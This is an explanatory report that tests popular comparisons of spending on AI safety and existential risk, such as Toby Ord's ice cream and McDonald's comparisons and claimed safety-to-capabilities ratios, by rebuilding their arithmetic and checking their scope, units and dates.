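# Popular comparisons of AI safety spending: where they come from and how reliable they are

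## What the comparisons claim and how to test them

Popular comparisons of AI safety spending measure the money, people or research devoted to preventing catastrophe against something larger or more familiar, such as a consumer product or the rest of the AI industry. Writers and campaigners use them to argue that societies neglect the gravest risks they face. Some cover only AI, while others cover every threat to humanity's survival, including AI. They circulate in talks, podcasts and news articles, usually as a single sentence without the underlying figures.

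### The usual wording

The ice cream claim comes from Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, quotes him telling one of its seminars that humanity spends "less on securing our long-term potential than we do on ice cream". In the slightly more careful version in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, Ord "estimates" that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks.

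The restaurant claim is about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. In the version from *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Convention has "just four employees, and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's". Those employees work for the Implementation Support Unit, a small United Nations office in Geneva that serves the treaty.

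Claims that safety is one or two percent of AI come in several forms. In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, says 99 percent of corporate investment goes to making models smarter and "one per cent goes to safety". Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) gives safety's share of "overall AI research" as 2 percent, a figure from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. A reader could easily miss that this is a share of research papers.

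Other comparisons are dollar ratios. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast with the technology critic Tristan Harris, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the claim that $2,000 is spent on making AI more powerful for every $1 spent on making it safe. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range of $200 to $1,200 for every $1 spent on safety and notes that the ratio depends on how you count.

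Hinton's split of 99 percent to 1 percent is a ratio of 99 to 1, while the ratio credited to Russell, 2,000 to 1, leaves safety with about 0.05 percent. The second ratio is about twenty times the first, and Globaia's whole range falls between them. All three could be right only if they describe different pools of money or different years.

### Existential risk, AI safety and capabilities work

This report follows Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) in defining an existential risk as a risk that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, even a new dark age.

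In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) dispute this definition. They argue that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, and that this rests on ethical assumptions most people don't share. One of those assumptions is longtermism, roughly the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. The choice of definition also changes spending totals. Counting only work against extinction gives a smaller total than also counting work against permanent tyranny, and including work on every large disaster gives a larger total than either.

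AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It overlaps with the prevention of existential risk, but neither contains the other. Much existential risk has nothing to do with AI, and Axios lists nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics alongside it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, gives Ord's estimate of a 17 percent chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, with about 10 points from AI that escapes human aims and about 3 from engineered pandemics. On those numbers, about two fifths of the risk comes from sources other than AI. A laboratory that monitors sewage for new pathogens, for example, may reduce existential risk without doing any AI safety work.

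AI safety also covers harms that aren't existential. Hinton distinguishes three kinds of harm from AI: people using it for crime, election interference or weapons; massive job losses; and AI itself taking over. Only a takeover is existential more or less by definition. Stopping chatbots from helping fraudsters is AI safety work on a broad definition, but money spent on it probably wouldn't count as spending to prevent extinction. So a spending total from the AI safety literature can't simply stand in for one from the existential risk literature, or vice versa, and a sentence that switches from "preventing extinction" to "AI safety" is no longer about the same spending.

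Capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful or more useful, is the natural comparison for AI safety work, but it is hard to separate from a laboratory's other activities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides an AI laboratory's computing power among capability research (which pushes the frontier forward), safety research (which yields knowledge that makes a later catastrophe less likely) and serving customers. Many dollar ratios have no separate category for serving customers. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips, of which 60 serve customers, 36 run capability research and 4 run safety research. Capability research outweighs safety research by 9 to 1. If the chips serving customers count as capabilities work, the ratio becomes 24 to 1, even though the chips are used in the same way. The same difficulty affects capital spending, meaning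 a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, because one data centre can host all three activities.

Some safety research can also advance capability, as Gan acknowledges. A familiar candidate is training a model to follow instructions, which makes the model less likely to do something its user didn't want and also improves the product. The choice of whether to count such work as safety spending can affect a comparison more than any later refinement of the figures.

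Lists of what counts as AI safety also differ. Leigh's list of defences against dangerous AI includes alignment research (getting systems to pursue what people want), interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does), evaluations, monitoring, and institutions willing to slow deployment when warning signs appear. Counting those institutions could mean including part of a regulator's budget, which a count of research grants would miss.

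### The parts of a comparison

Every one of these claims has the same skeleton. There is a safety total, which is the sum, headcount or paper count that the claim presents as small. There is a comparator, the thing the safety total stands against. Both need a unit and a year, and each has a scope, meaning what its figure includes and leaves out. Laid out this way, the usual wordings look like this:

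| Claim | Safety total | Comparator | Unit | Year in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | World spending against existential risk | World spending on ice cream | Money | None |
| Restaurant | Budget of the treaty's support office | "Budget" of an average McDonald's | Money | None |
| One percent, Hinton's form | Corporate investment in safety | Corporate investment in smarter models | Share of money | None |
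| Two percent, Semafor's form | Research on AI safety | All AI research | Share of papers | None |
| 2,000 to 1 | Spending on making AI safe | Spending on making AI more powerful | Ratio of money | None |

The last column poses a problem because each claim is in the present tense, so a reader in 2026 can't tell whether the numbers date from last year or from before the current AI boom. The restaurant row is also ambiguous because "budget" could mean a restaurant's revenue or its running costs.

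After identifying the parts of a comparison, a reader can check whether they match. Four mismatches are common and serious enough to check for every time.

A comparison may set revenue, which is what customers pay, against a safety budget, which is what an organisation spends. Suppose a bakery sells $1 million of bread a year and spends $800,000 on flour, wages and rent. A charity that spends $900,000 a year is smaller than the bakery measured by its sales, but larger measured by its costs. Comparing revenue with spending may still be interesting, but the wording should make clear which figure is which.

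A comparison may set one year of spending against a commitment that covers several. If a company promises $50 million for a factory over five years and a safety institute spends $5 million a year, the headline ratio is 10 to 1, but the yearly ratio is 2 to 1. Large announcements in the AI industry often cover several years, so this error usually makes safety spending look smaller relative to industry spending than it is.

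A comparison may set public spending on one side against private spending on the other. If a government spends $8 million on road safety and carmakers in that country spend $40 million on crash tests, a count of public budgets would include only a sixth of the total. A count of charitable grants can make the reverse error by leaving out what companies and governments spend. Comparisons of AI safety spending are open to both errors because philanthropists, companies and governments all fund it and report their spending differently.

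The last mismatch is between spending and the things counted in its place, such as papers and staff. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers, 2 of them on safety, and each safety paper costs $50,000 while each of the others costs $500,000. Safety is then 2 percent of the papers but about 0.2 percent of the money. Headcounts have the same problem, because salaries differ and a researcher who uses a thousand chips costs more than one who uses a laptop. People presumably count papers because outsiders can do it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, for example, uses a language model to sort publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles into safety, capabilities and other. The result is a share of what the companies chose to publish and doesn't measure what any of the work cost.

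### How large an error would reverse the claim

Figures for safety spending are often rough, so it helps to know how rough they can be before a comparison breaks. The margin is a simple measure of this:

margin = comparator ÷ safety total

A comparison's margin is how many times larger the safety total would have to be for the claim to fail. Suppose someone claims that a town spends less on fire prevention than on fireworks, and finds $1 spent on prevention and $60 on fireworks. The margin is 60, so the claim would still be true if the researcher had missed nine tenths of the prevention spending. It fails only if the true prevention total is at least 60 times the stated one. If the figures were $1.40 and $2.80, the margin would be 2, and one overlooked $1.40 budget line for prevention would make the totals equal and the claim false.

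Errors in the comparator also matter, because they compound errors in the safety total. If the safety total is too low by one factor and the comparator too high by another, the claim reverses when the product of the two factors exceeds the margin. In the $2.80 case, a safety total 1.5 times too low and a comparator 1.4 times too high would together reverse the claim, though neither would alone. The corrected figures would be $2.10 for prevention and $2.00 for fireworks. The same errors would not come close to reversing the claim in the $60 case.

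The margin also shows how quickly a claim can go out of date. If the comparator stays constant, a claim with a margin of 2 stops being true once the safety total doubles, while a claim with a margin of 60 stays true through five doublings and becomes false at the sixth.

There are two complications. The calculation assumes that the two sides are separate pots of money, and with percentages they often aren't. Suppose a company spends $100, of which $1 is recorded as safety. Against the other $99 the margin is 99. But if the missing safety money is hiding inside that $99, under some other label, then every dollar moved to the safety column also leaves the comparator, and the two sides are level at $50 each. A safety total 50 times too low is enough. If the missing money comes from outside the company, the full 99 applies. (Setting safety against the whole $100 is no use for this test, because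 a part can't exceed the whole.)

An ice cream comparison claims only that one total is less than another, and the margin tests that claim. A ratio such as "2,000 to 1" also claims a size. If the true safety total is twice the one used, the true ratio is 1,000 to 1. Capabilities work still gets far more money, but the stated ratio is wrong by a factor of two. Similarly, a claim of "one percent" is wrong by a factor of three if the true figure is three percent. Ratios and percentages therefore need a check of both the direction and the number.

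A claim with a wide margin can still be wrong, because the margin measures how large an error would have to be to overturn it, not how likely such an error is. A margin of 2 may be secure if both figures come from audited accounts with the same scope, since audits seldom miss half of a small office's budget, but even a margin of 60 may not be enough if nobody has settled what the safety total includes. For example, Leigh's defences against engineered pandemics include wastewater monitoring, rapid diagnostics and public-health systems that can expand quickly, nearly all of which countries also want for ordinary disease. The decision to count all, some or none of that money could change a total by far more than any arithmetic error.

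### Five kinds of drift

Even a careful comparison can drift, meaning that its scope, unit, date, certainty or attribution changes as people repeat it. Suppose that in 2019 an economist estimates that a town council spends roughly $1 on flood defences for every $50 on roads.

- Scope drifts when "the council" becomes "the town", which quietly takes in every householder who has bought a pump.
- The unit drifts when $1 in $50 turns into one engineer in fifty.
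- The date drifts when somebody in 2026 writes that the council "spends" this much, on the strength of the 2019 figures.
- Certainty drifts when "estimates" and "roughly" drop out and leave a flat statement of fact.
- Attribution drifts when the credit goes to the mayor who quoted the figure in a speech, and the economist disappears.

Changes of scope, unit or date can alter the margin, sometimes enough to make a true claim false even if the number stays the same. Omitting that a figure is an estimate, or where it came from, doesn't change the arithmetic but makes the claim harder to check. Readers don't know there is an estimate to question, or they look for the calculation in the mayor's speech, which never contained it.

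## Existential risk and ice cream

The ice cream comparison comes from the second chapter of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, in a passage on how little money the world devotes to existential risk. Ord first mentions the tiny budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, then compares the tens of millions of dollars spent on reducing existential risk from AI with the billions spent on making AI more capable. He concedes that total spending on existential risk is hard to calculate precisely, but he is confident that humanity spends more every year on ice cream than on making sure that the technologies it develops don't destroy it.

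Ord's claim about the technologies humanity develops is narrower than the version most people repeat. Read strictly, it leaves out asteroids, supervolcanoes and probably natural pandemics. But Ord himself drops the restriction to technology. He ends the same chapter by suggesting that humanity start by spending more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and then decide how much further to go. On page 186 he again compares spending on ice cream with what the world spends on "securing its potential". By that point the safety total seems to cover existential risk of every kind, so Ord had already broadened the claim before any journalist repeated it.

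Ord uses the comparison to illustrate neglect, then explains why the neglect occurs. Protection from existential risk is a global public good, so everybody benefits whether or not they helped to pay. Britain has slightly less than 1 percent of the world's people, so if its government alone paid for a protective measure, its citizens would receive only about a hundredth of the benefit. Russia would receive about a fiftieth, the United States a twentieth and China a fifth. Ord adds a psychological reason, scope insensitivity, which is people's failure to care ten times as much about something ten times as important. That may be part of the appeal of ice cream as a comparison, since most people have bought one but few have any feel for a billion dollars.

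### The arithmetic

In an endnote, Ord gives the size of the world ice cream market as $60 billion in 2018. The figure comes from IMARC Group, a market research company.

A market size of this kind estimates sellers' revenue for one year. That revenue is what customers spend, so the figure fits a claim about spending on ice cream. Market researchers compile these totals from company accounts, trade statistics and surveys. They have to decide whether to count frozen yoghurt, whether to include scoops sold in cafés, and whether to value a tub at the factory price or the shop price. Firms that make these choices differently can publish quite different totals for the same year.

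For the other side of the comparison, Ord writes on page 186 that the world spends "less than a thousandth of a percent of gross world product" on existential risks. Gross world product is the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, and in 2018 it was about $86 trillion. So:

$86 trillion × 0.00001 = $0.86 billion

$60 billion ÷ $0.86 billion ≈ 70

Ice cream spending came to about $8 for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, and spending on avoiding existential catastrophe came to at most 11 cents each. Ord gives only an upper limit for the second total, so by his figures the world spent at least about 70 times as much on ice cream. If the true total were $100 million, it would be 600 times as much.

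The margin is wide enough that the comparison holds whether or not frozen yoghurt is counted as ice cream. If the real ice cream market were half the size of IMARC's estimate, people would still spend about 35 times as much on ice cream as on existential risk. If Ord's upper limit were also five times too low, the ratio would still be 7 to 1.

On page 186, Ord also proposes raising spending by at least a factor of 100, which he says would take it past ice cream. A hundred times $0.86 billion is $86 billion, or about 1.4 times the ice cream market, so a hundredfold increase would be enough if current spending is close to his upper limit. If current spending were $600 million, a hundredfold increase would only match the ice cream market. If it were $100 million, it would have to rise more than six hundredfold. Ord's "at least" allows for these cases, but the arithmetic shows that exceeding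 ice cream spending is a rough target and that he didn't derive it from an estimate of what protection would cost.

Ord suggests that "a full 1 percent" of gross world product may be a good longer-term target. In 2018 that would have been $860 billion, about 14 times the ice cream market. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk alone can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers. The comparison with ice cream doesn't itself establish whether current spending is too low.

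Ord later defended his 1 percent target in an online discussion of how much governments should spend on preventing catastrophes. He thought it fairly close to a proposal for the United States to spend $400 billion, which he put at 2 percent of a year's GDP. The proposal's backers liked his target but pointed out that they meant the $400 billion to last a decade. That makes it about 0.2 percent of GDP a year, a fifth of Ord's target.

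### What counts as spending on existential risk

The claim depends much more on which spending is counted than on the accuracy of the figures. Adding about $59 billion a year of relevant spending that Ord left out would reverse it. *Climate change*, a problem profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts current spending on that problem alone at probably more than $640 billion a year, over ten times the amount needed.

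Ord counts climate change as an existential risk. AlterNet's interview-based article *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he gives it about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, the same as nuclear war. His original wording about technology also doesn't clearly exclude climate change, since coal-fired power stations and petrol engines are technologies humanity developed.

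Counting all climate spending would be generous, because much of it pays for power stations that people would have needed anyway. But the claim doesn't require all of it to fail:

| What the safety total includes | Rough yearly total | Compared with $60 billion of ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Work targeted at existential risk | Under $0.9 billion | Ice cream is about 70 times larger, or more |
| The same, plus 5 percent of climate spending | About $33 billion | Ice cream is nearly twice as large |
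| The same, plus 10 percent of climate spending | About $65 billion | The claim is false |
| The same, plus all climate spending | Over $640 billion | The claim is false by a factor of more than ten |

The ice cream claim, in its general form, is false if a tenth of climate spending counts as protection against existential catastrophe. The exact threshold is a little over 9 percent, though it would change if both figures came from the same year, because the climate figure is more recent. Ice cream sales would have to be more than ten times higher to exceed total climate spending.

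Counting asteroid tracking doesn't make the claim false. Tracking would have to cost nearly $60 billion a year to do that by itself, and NASA's entire budget is only about $25 billion. Nuclear arms control institutions are also cheap. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, spends well under $1 billion a year. Diplomats and treaty offices add to this, but are unlikely to add tens of billions.

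The total spent on reducing existential risk can depend on what a person thinks reduces it. Governments that keep nuclear weapons, for example, usually say that the weapons prevent war by deterring attack. Anyone who accepts this would have to count the cost of the arsenals, which is tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone, and the claim about ice cream could well be false. Most people who worry about existential risk would find it absurd to include the arsenals, because they also make a nuclear catastrophe possible.

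Pandemic preparedness is the hardest item to classify because it has no clear boundary. A narrow count would include only work against the worst engineered pathogens. A wider one would add vaccine research, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment, and a still wider one would add part of the ordinary health system. The widest would also include the response to an outbreak. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites an argument by Jones that starts from spending of around 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from COVID. For a country with an output of $2 trillion, that is $80 billion, which is more than the world spent on ice cream in 2018. A broad enough definition of pandemic spending can therefore reverse the ice cream claim in a bad year, even if climate spending is excluded, but the narrow definition does not.

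### Ord's likely reply

Ord would presumably reply that this spending counts only if its purpose is to prevent an existential catastrophe, because his figure on page 186 is for targeted work. His definition of existential risk, which excludes recoverable disasters, supports that reply. He told Axios in March 2020 that COVID wasn't a plausible existential threat, so government spending to fight it wouldn't count.

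There is a good case for this reading. Without some test of purpose, the safety total has no limit, because schools, courts and foreign ministries all make civilisation slightly less likely to collapse. Ord also gives evidence that large budgets for a subject can neglect the existential risks within it. He notes in the second chapter that scientists have put great effort into understanding climate change but have done very little research on warming of more than 6°C, which official reports and policy debates ignore. Similarly, he notes that the United States and Russia have been able to launch hundreds of missiles within minutes ever since 1991, yet researchers had published only two climate models of a full-scale war between them in that time.

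80,000 Hours judges climate change hundreds of times less likely to cause human extinction directly than risks such as catastrophic pandemics. Even when it includes indirect routes, such as climate change making a war between great powers more likely, it judges nuclear war and pandemics more than ten times as likely as climate change to cause extinction. If that is right, most of the $640 billion is spent on preventing harms that are terrible but not existential. Ord's estimates also support this. He puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, which is about 0.6 percent of his total risk of 1 in 6.

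A measure can reduce existential risk without anybody intending it to. Cutting carbon emissions, whatever the motive, makes every level of warming less likely, including levels beyond 6°C, which almost nobody studies. Similarly, AlterNet suggests that extensive efforts to prevent the next natural pandemic might also strengthen humanity's defences against engineered pathogens, which Ord considers far more dangerous. Ord's rule would exclude nearly all of this spending.

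Purpose is also hard to observe. Two laboratories might run the same programme to detect new viruses in sewage, one funded by a donor who worries about extinction and the other by a city that wants warning of the next flu season. A count by purpose includes only the first. The more useful a safeguard is in ordinary life, the more likely such a count is to miss it, because somebody is more likely to pay for it for ordinary reasons.

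Ord's reply supports a narrower version of the claim, that humanity spends far less on work specifically meant to prevent existential catastrophe than on ice cream. This version is true, and it reflects how few people do such work for a living. The broader version, that humanity spends less on everything that reduces the risk of existential catastrophe than on ice cream, is false on any fairly generous count of climate and health spending. Someone who hears the one-line comparison can't tell which version is meant, and the broader reading is probably the more natural one.

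### How the claim changed in retelling

The Axios version, published the month the book came out, widens the claim from dangerous technologies to existential risks in general. It also calls the claim an estimate, which sounds more cautious than Ord, who was confident about which side was larger. The word might also suggest that he had calculated a total for the comparison.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative published Ord's own wording. In *NTI Seminar*, Lacey quotes him opening a talk with the line about "securing our long-term potential". This is almost the phrase from page 186, and it is the broadest version in circulation, since a listener could reasonably think that education or clean energy secures humanity's long-term potential. Ord chose looser wording for a live audience, and it circulated without the book's discussion of what he meant.

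Lacey's report also changes two other figures that appear with the ice cream comparison. It says Ord suggests that a commitment to reducing existential risk should "begin with 1% of global GDP", but the book starts with spending more than the world spends on ice cream and offers 1 percent as a longer-term target. On 2018 figures, that raises the starting amount from somewhere above $60 billion to about $860 billion. The report also gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of human extinction, but in the book that figure covers every existential catastrophe, including those that leave people alive. Leigh makes the same change in his lecture, where he defines extinction as the complete loss of the species and then attributes odds of 1 in 6 to Ord. This change matters for spending comparisons because it pairs a risk estimate that covers all existential catastrophes with spending that sounds as if it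 is meant to prevent only extinction.

The AlterNet article claims early on that humanity spends fewer resources on preventing an existential catastrophe than on ice cream. Near the end, it claims that humanity spends "much more" on ice cream than on "preventing the end of the world". Ord's original sentence claims only that one side is bigger, but "much" is fair if the total covers only targeted work, since a margin of 70 or more is large. "The end of the world" is less helpful because, as Ord warns in his second chapter, people may use the phrase for a collapse of civilisation that falls outside his definition.

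Comparing ice cream with AI safety alone would change the claim's scope again, but the result would be easier to defend than the original. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) estimates that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. The $60 billion figure for ice cream is nearly 600 times that. Counting spending on wind farms or hospitals couldn't reverse this comparison, because they have nothing to do with AI. But this would be a new claim, and its truth wouldn't make the broader one true.

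### Whether the claim holds in 2026

Ice cream sales have probably risen since 2018, if only because of inflation. Growth of 4 percent a year, for example, would bring the market to about $82 billion in 2026. Targeted spending would need to have grown about seventyfold from the upper limit Ord gave to overtake even the 2018 figure of $60 billion.

AI safety spending has grown perhaps a few times over, from the tens of millions of dollars reported in *The Precipice* to more than $100 million in 2024. Even if the 2024 total missed nine tenths of the relevant work, the corrected figure would be about $1 billion. Targeted spending on engineered pandemics, nuclear war and all other existential risks would then have to exceed $59 billion for the total to pass spending on ice cream. That seems very unlikely unless one counts general health or climate budgets.

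The narrow claim therefore almost certainly still holds, even if the figures on both sides of the comparison are far off. The broad claim was already doubtful in 2020. Climate spending is above $640 billion a year, so the broad claim remains false if even a tenth of that counts as spending to reduce existential risk.

### An earlier list with ice cream in it

Ice cream appeared in spending comparisons long before Ord's book. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1998* compared spending on consumer goods with the cost of meeting basic needs in developing countries. According to the report, Europeans spent $11 billion a year on ice cream, while basic education for everyone would have cost an additional $6 billion a year, and water and sanitation for everyone an additional $9 billion. Writers and campaigners have repeated the list many times since. Ord may never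 have seen it, and ice cream is an obvious example of a familiar product that people enjoy but could live without.

The United Nations figures compare spending on ice cream with the extra money needed to solve a problem. They show that Europeans spent more on ice cream than it would have cost to give every child in developing countries a basic education. Ord instead compares spending on ice cream with what people already spend on reducing existential risk. His comparison shows that current spending is small, but not how much would be adequate.

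## The Biological Weapons Convention and a McDonald's restaurant

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. It covers germs and toxins intended for hostile use, as well as the equipment to deliver them. The treaty took effect in 1975. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 member countries. The treaty has no inspectors. Members promise to report each year on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but only slightly more than half of them do. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The treaty's only other mechanisms are meetings in Geneva and the Implementation Support Unit, whose few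 staff organise those meetings, collect the reports and encourage other countries to join.

The restaurant comparison appears in *The Precipice*, just before Ord's ice cream claim. Ord puts the Convention's annual budget at $1.4 million and says this is less than the budget of an average McDonald's. In an endnote, he says it costs $2.8 million to run the restaurant. For the treaty, he cites a 2019 paper on budgetary and financial matters by the Unit, and for the restaurant, he cites pages 14 and 20 of the company's 2018 annual report.

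The book appears to be the origin of the claim. Diplomats had complained for years about how little money the treaty received, so someone may have made a similar comparison earlier, but not with these figures, because McDonald's didn't publish its 2018 accounts until early 2019.

### Rebuilding the $2.8 million

The two pages Ord cites don't state what an average restaurant costs to run, but they contain what a reader needs to work it out. On page 14, McDonald's counts the restaurants that it operated itself, which numbered 3,133 at the end of 2017 and 2,770 at the end of 2018. On page 20 it puts the year's expenses for those restaurants at $8,266 million. So:

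(3,133 + 2,770) ÷ 2 = 2,951.5 restaurants on average during 2018

$8,266 million ÷ 2,951.5 = $2.80 million per restaurant

This is almost certainly Ord's method. McDonald's was selling restaurants to franchisees throughout the year, so the result depends on which count is used. Dividing by the number at the start of the year gives $2.64 million and dividing by the number at the end gives $2.98 million, while dividing by the average gives Ord's $2.8 million.

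The $2.8 million includes food, packaging, wages and rent, but not head office staff. It is a running cost, so comparing it with a treaty's budget is fair. The claim also holds if a restaurant's "budget" means its revenue, because sales at the same restaurants came to $10,013 million, or $3.39 million each.

The phrase "average McDonald's" is harder to defend. About 93 percent of McDonald's restaurants in 2018 belonged to franchisees, independent owners who pay the company fees to use its name and menu. Ord's figure covers only the other 7 percent. McDonald's doesn't publish franchisees' spending, but it does publish their sales, which were $86.134 billion in 2018. There were about 34,600 franchised restaurants on average that year, so sales were about $2.49 million per restaurant, roughly a quarter less than at company-owned restaurants.

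The likely reason is that McDonald's tends to keep restaurants for itself in rich countries and hands nearly all of them to local licensees elsewhere. Its latest annual report, the *Form 10-K* for 2025, shows this pattern. Sales that year averaged about $4.0 million per restaurant in the United States, $4.5 million in a group of established markets abroad that includes France and Germany, and $1.8 million in the markets that McDonald's leaves mostly to licensees. Those last markets had 46 percent of all McDonald's restaurants but produced less than 5 percent of sales at company-operated ones.

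The restaurants that McDonald's runs itself spent about 83 cents for every dollar of sales in 2018. If franchised restaurants spent the same share, the average McDonald's cost about $2.1 million to run. On this rough estimate, the restaurant still costs more than the treaty, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Franchisees also pay rent and royalties to McDonald's, so their costs may be higher.

### What the $1.4 million pays for

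A Convention budget normally covers more than the Unit, although people usually describe the $1.4 million as the Unit's budget. The United Nations' *Estimated costs of the intersessional programme of the Convention*, a budget note for 2012 to 2015, includes the Unit in the same programme as the yearly meetings of experts and member states. These meetings need interpreters and translators in six languages. If the 2019 budget had the same structure, the Unit cost well under $1.4 million. Wiblin and colleagues mention "four employees", which could easily make readers think the whole sum went on four people.

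The budget leaves out nearly everything that governments do to implement the treaty. Each member has to ban biological weapons in its own law and enforce the ban, and a public database lists more than 1,500 laws and regulations members have passed to do this. Police, customs officers and laboratory regulators enforce the ban at national expense. The budget also excludes biodefence, which includes vaccines, detectors and protective equipment. It doesn't cover work elsewhere in the United Nations system either, such as the World Health Organization's response to outbreaks and the Secretary-General's arrangements for investigating an alleged attack.

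Some of the missing money pays for the treaty's own activities. According to CBW Events, Richard Guthrie's reporting service on the treaty's meetings, 33 experts from developing countries attended the August 2026 session through a sponsorship programme. The Unit runs the programme, but Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the European Union pay for it. Private donors contribute too. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended about $156,000 for a single workshop on verifying compliance with the Convention, equal to 11 percent of the treaty's 2019 budget.

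These omissions matter much more here than similar ones would in the ice cream comparison, because the larger figure here is only twice the smaller one, rather than about 70 times. Another $1.4 million a year in donations would bring the treaty level with Ord's restaurant, and $700,000 would bring it level with the lower average of $2.1 million. Both figures in the original comparison are reliable, since one comes from company accounts and the other from an official budget paper. But counting the treaty's donations as well as its budget, or using a typical franchise instead of a company restaurant, could change the result.

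### The chemical and nuclear bodies

It is more informative to compare the Unit with the organisations that deal with other weapons of mass destruction. The Unit had four employees, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has around 2,600. The chemical weapons body had a budget of roughly €70 million in 2019, more than 50 times the Convention's.

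Much of the gap exists because those organisations check what countries are doing. The chemical weapons body sends inspectors to industrial plants and has watched countries destroy their declared stockpiles. Inspection and verification take somewhat less than half of its budget, and removing that share would still leave it with about 30 times as much money as the Convention. That subtraction doesn't remove the full cost of inspection, however, since many of the laboratories, trainers, lawyers and personnel officers in the rest of the budget are there to support the inspectors.

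The IAEA's total needs a different correction, because only about two fifths of its regular budget goes on nuclear verification. The agency also advises on reactor safety and helps countries use radiation in medicine and farming, work that has little to do with weapons. If its staff are split in the same way as that budget, about 1,000 of them work on verification.

The commission preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty is an intermediate case. It employs around 280 people, although it can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Most of its work is running a worldwide network of sensors that would detect a nuclear explosion. A treaty body can evidently need 70 times the Unit's staff without inspecting sites, but only if it has some other way of detecting violations.

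From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a new organisation whose inspectors would have made regular visits to declared biological sites and investigated suspicious ones. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's 210-page draft, arguing that the scheme wouldn't improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests, and the talks collapsed. Members created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006, with three staff and a mandate to provide administrative support.

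The budget is tiny mainly because governments couldn't agree to verify the ban, so they never created an inspectorate to fund. A critic of the restaurant comparison could fairly say that $1.4 million is reasonable for a small secretariat and some meetings. Extra money alone wouldn't create an equivalent of the chemical weapons body, because biology is harder to inspect. A small sample of a pathogen can quickly grow into a dangerous quantity, the equipment that grows it also makes vaccines, and a cheating laboratory can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. *Reflections on the Biological Weapons Convention*, written by someone who attended the December 2023 meetings, expresses doubt that a few million dollars more would achieve much.

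Ord's defenders make a good point when they answer that the lack of an inspectorate is itself the neglect. The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that took formal custody of the treaty, and it then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed up to 65,000 people. A four-person institution can't look for a programme of that size. This argument is stronger than the restaurant comparison and doesn't depend on how much McDonald's spends on its kitchens.

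### The arrears of 2017 and 2018

Member countries fund the Convention in shares set by an agreed scale, and some pay late or not at all. The United Nations doesn't cover such gaps from its regular budget, so the Convention can spend only what its members have sent. By 2017 unpaid dues had put both the meetings and the Unit's staffing in doubt, and in 2018 the shortage cut short the members' annual meeting.

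That meeting agreed on several remedies. The main one was a Working Capital Fund, a reserve of voluntary contributions that can pay for approved activities until the dues arrive. Members welcomed an improvement in the finances at the 2022 review conference, one of the meetings held roughly every five years to make the larger decisions about the treaty. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) now makes slow payers easy to identify by posting regular statements of contributions on its *Latest Information* page, including separate ones for March, April and May 2025.

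The arrears slightly strengthen Ord's claim, because a budget shows what members agreed to spend, not what they paid. If members had withheld a tenth of the 2019 budget, the Convention would have had $1.26 million, and the restaurant's figure would have been 2.2 times as large. The arrears probably affected the Convention's work more than the comparison, since a staff this small can't easily cope with losing even one salary.

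### Whether the claim holds in 2026

Both figures in the comparison have grown since Ord wrote. McDonald's company-operated restaurants had expenses of $8,268 million in 2025, almost exactly the same as in 2018, but there were fewer of them, about 2,042 on average. The cost per restaurant therefore rose to $4.05 million.

| Yearly amount per restaurant | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs, company-operated | $2.80 million | $4.05 million |
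| Sales, company-operated | $3.39 million | $4.75 million |
| Sales, franchised | $2.49 million | $3.06 million |
| Running costs, all restaurants (estimate) | $2.1 million | $2.7 million |

The estimates in the last row assume that every restaurant spends the same share of its sales as the company's own do.

On Ord's method, the Convention's budget would have to have nearly tripled since 2019 to overtake the restaurant. The Convention has become busier. At the 2022 conference, members renewed the Unit's expiring mandate and added one full-time post for 2023 to 2027. They also set up a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) reported that the group received 15 days of meetings a year.

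The staff is still very small. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers of the Unit and an intern who served the meeting. The list covers one event, and donors may fund some of the posts, so it doesn't show that the regular budget pays five salaries.

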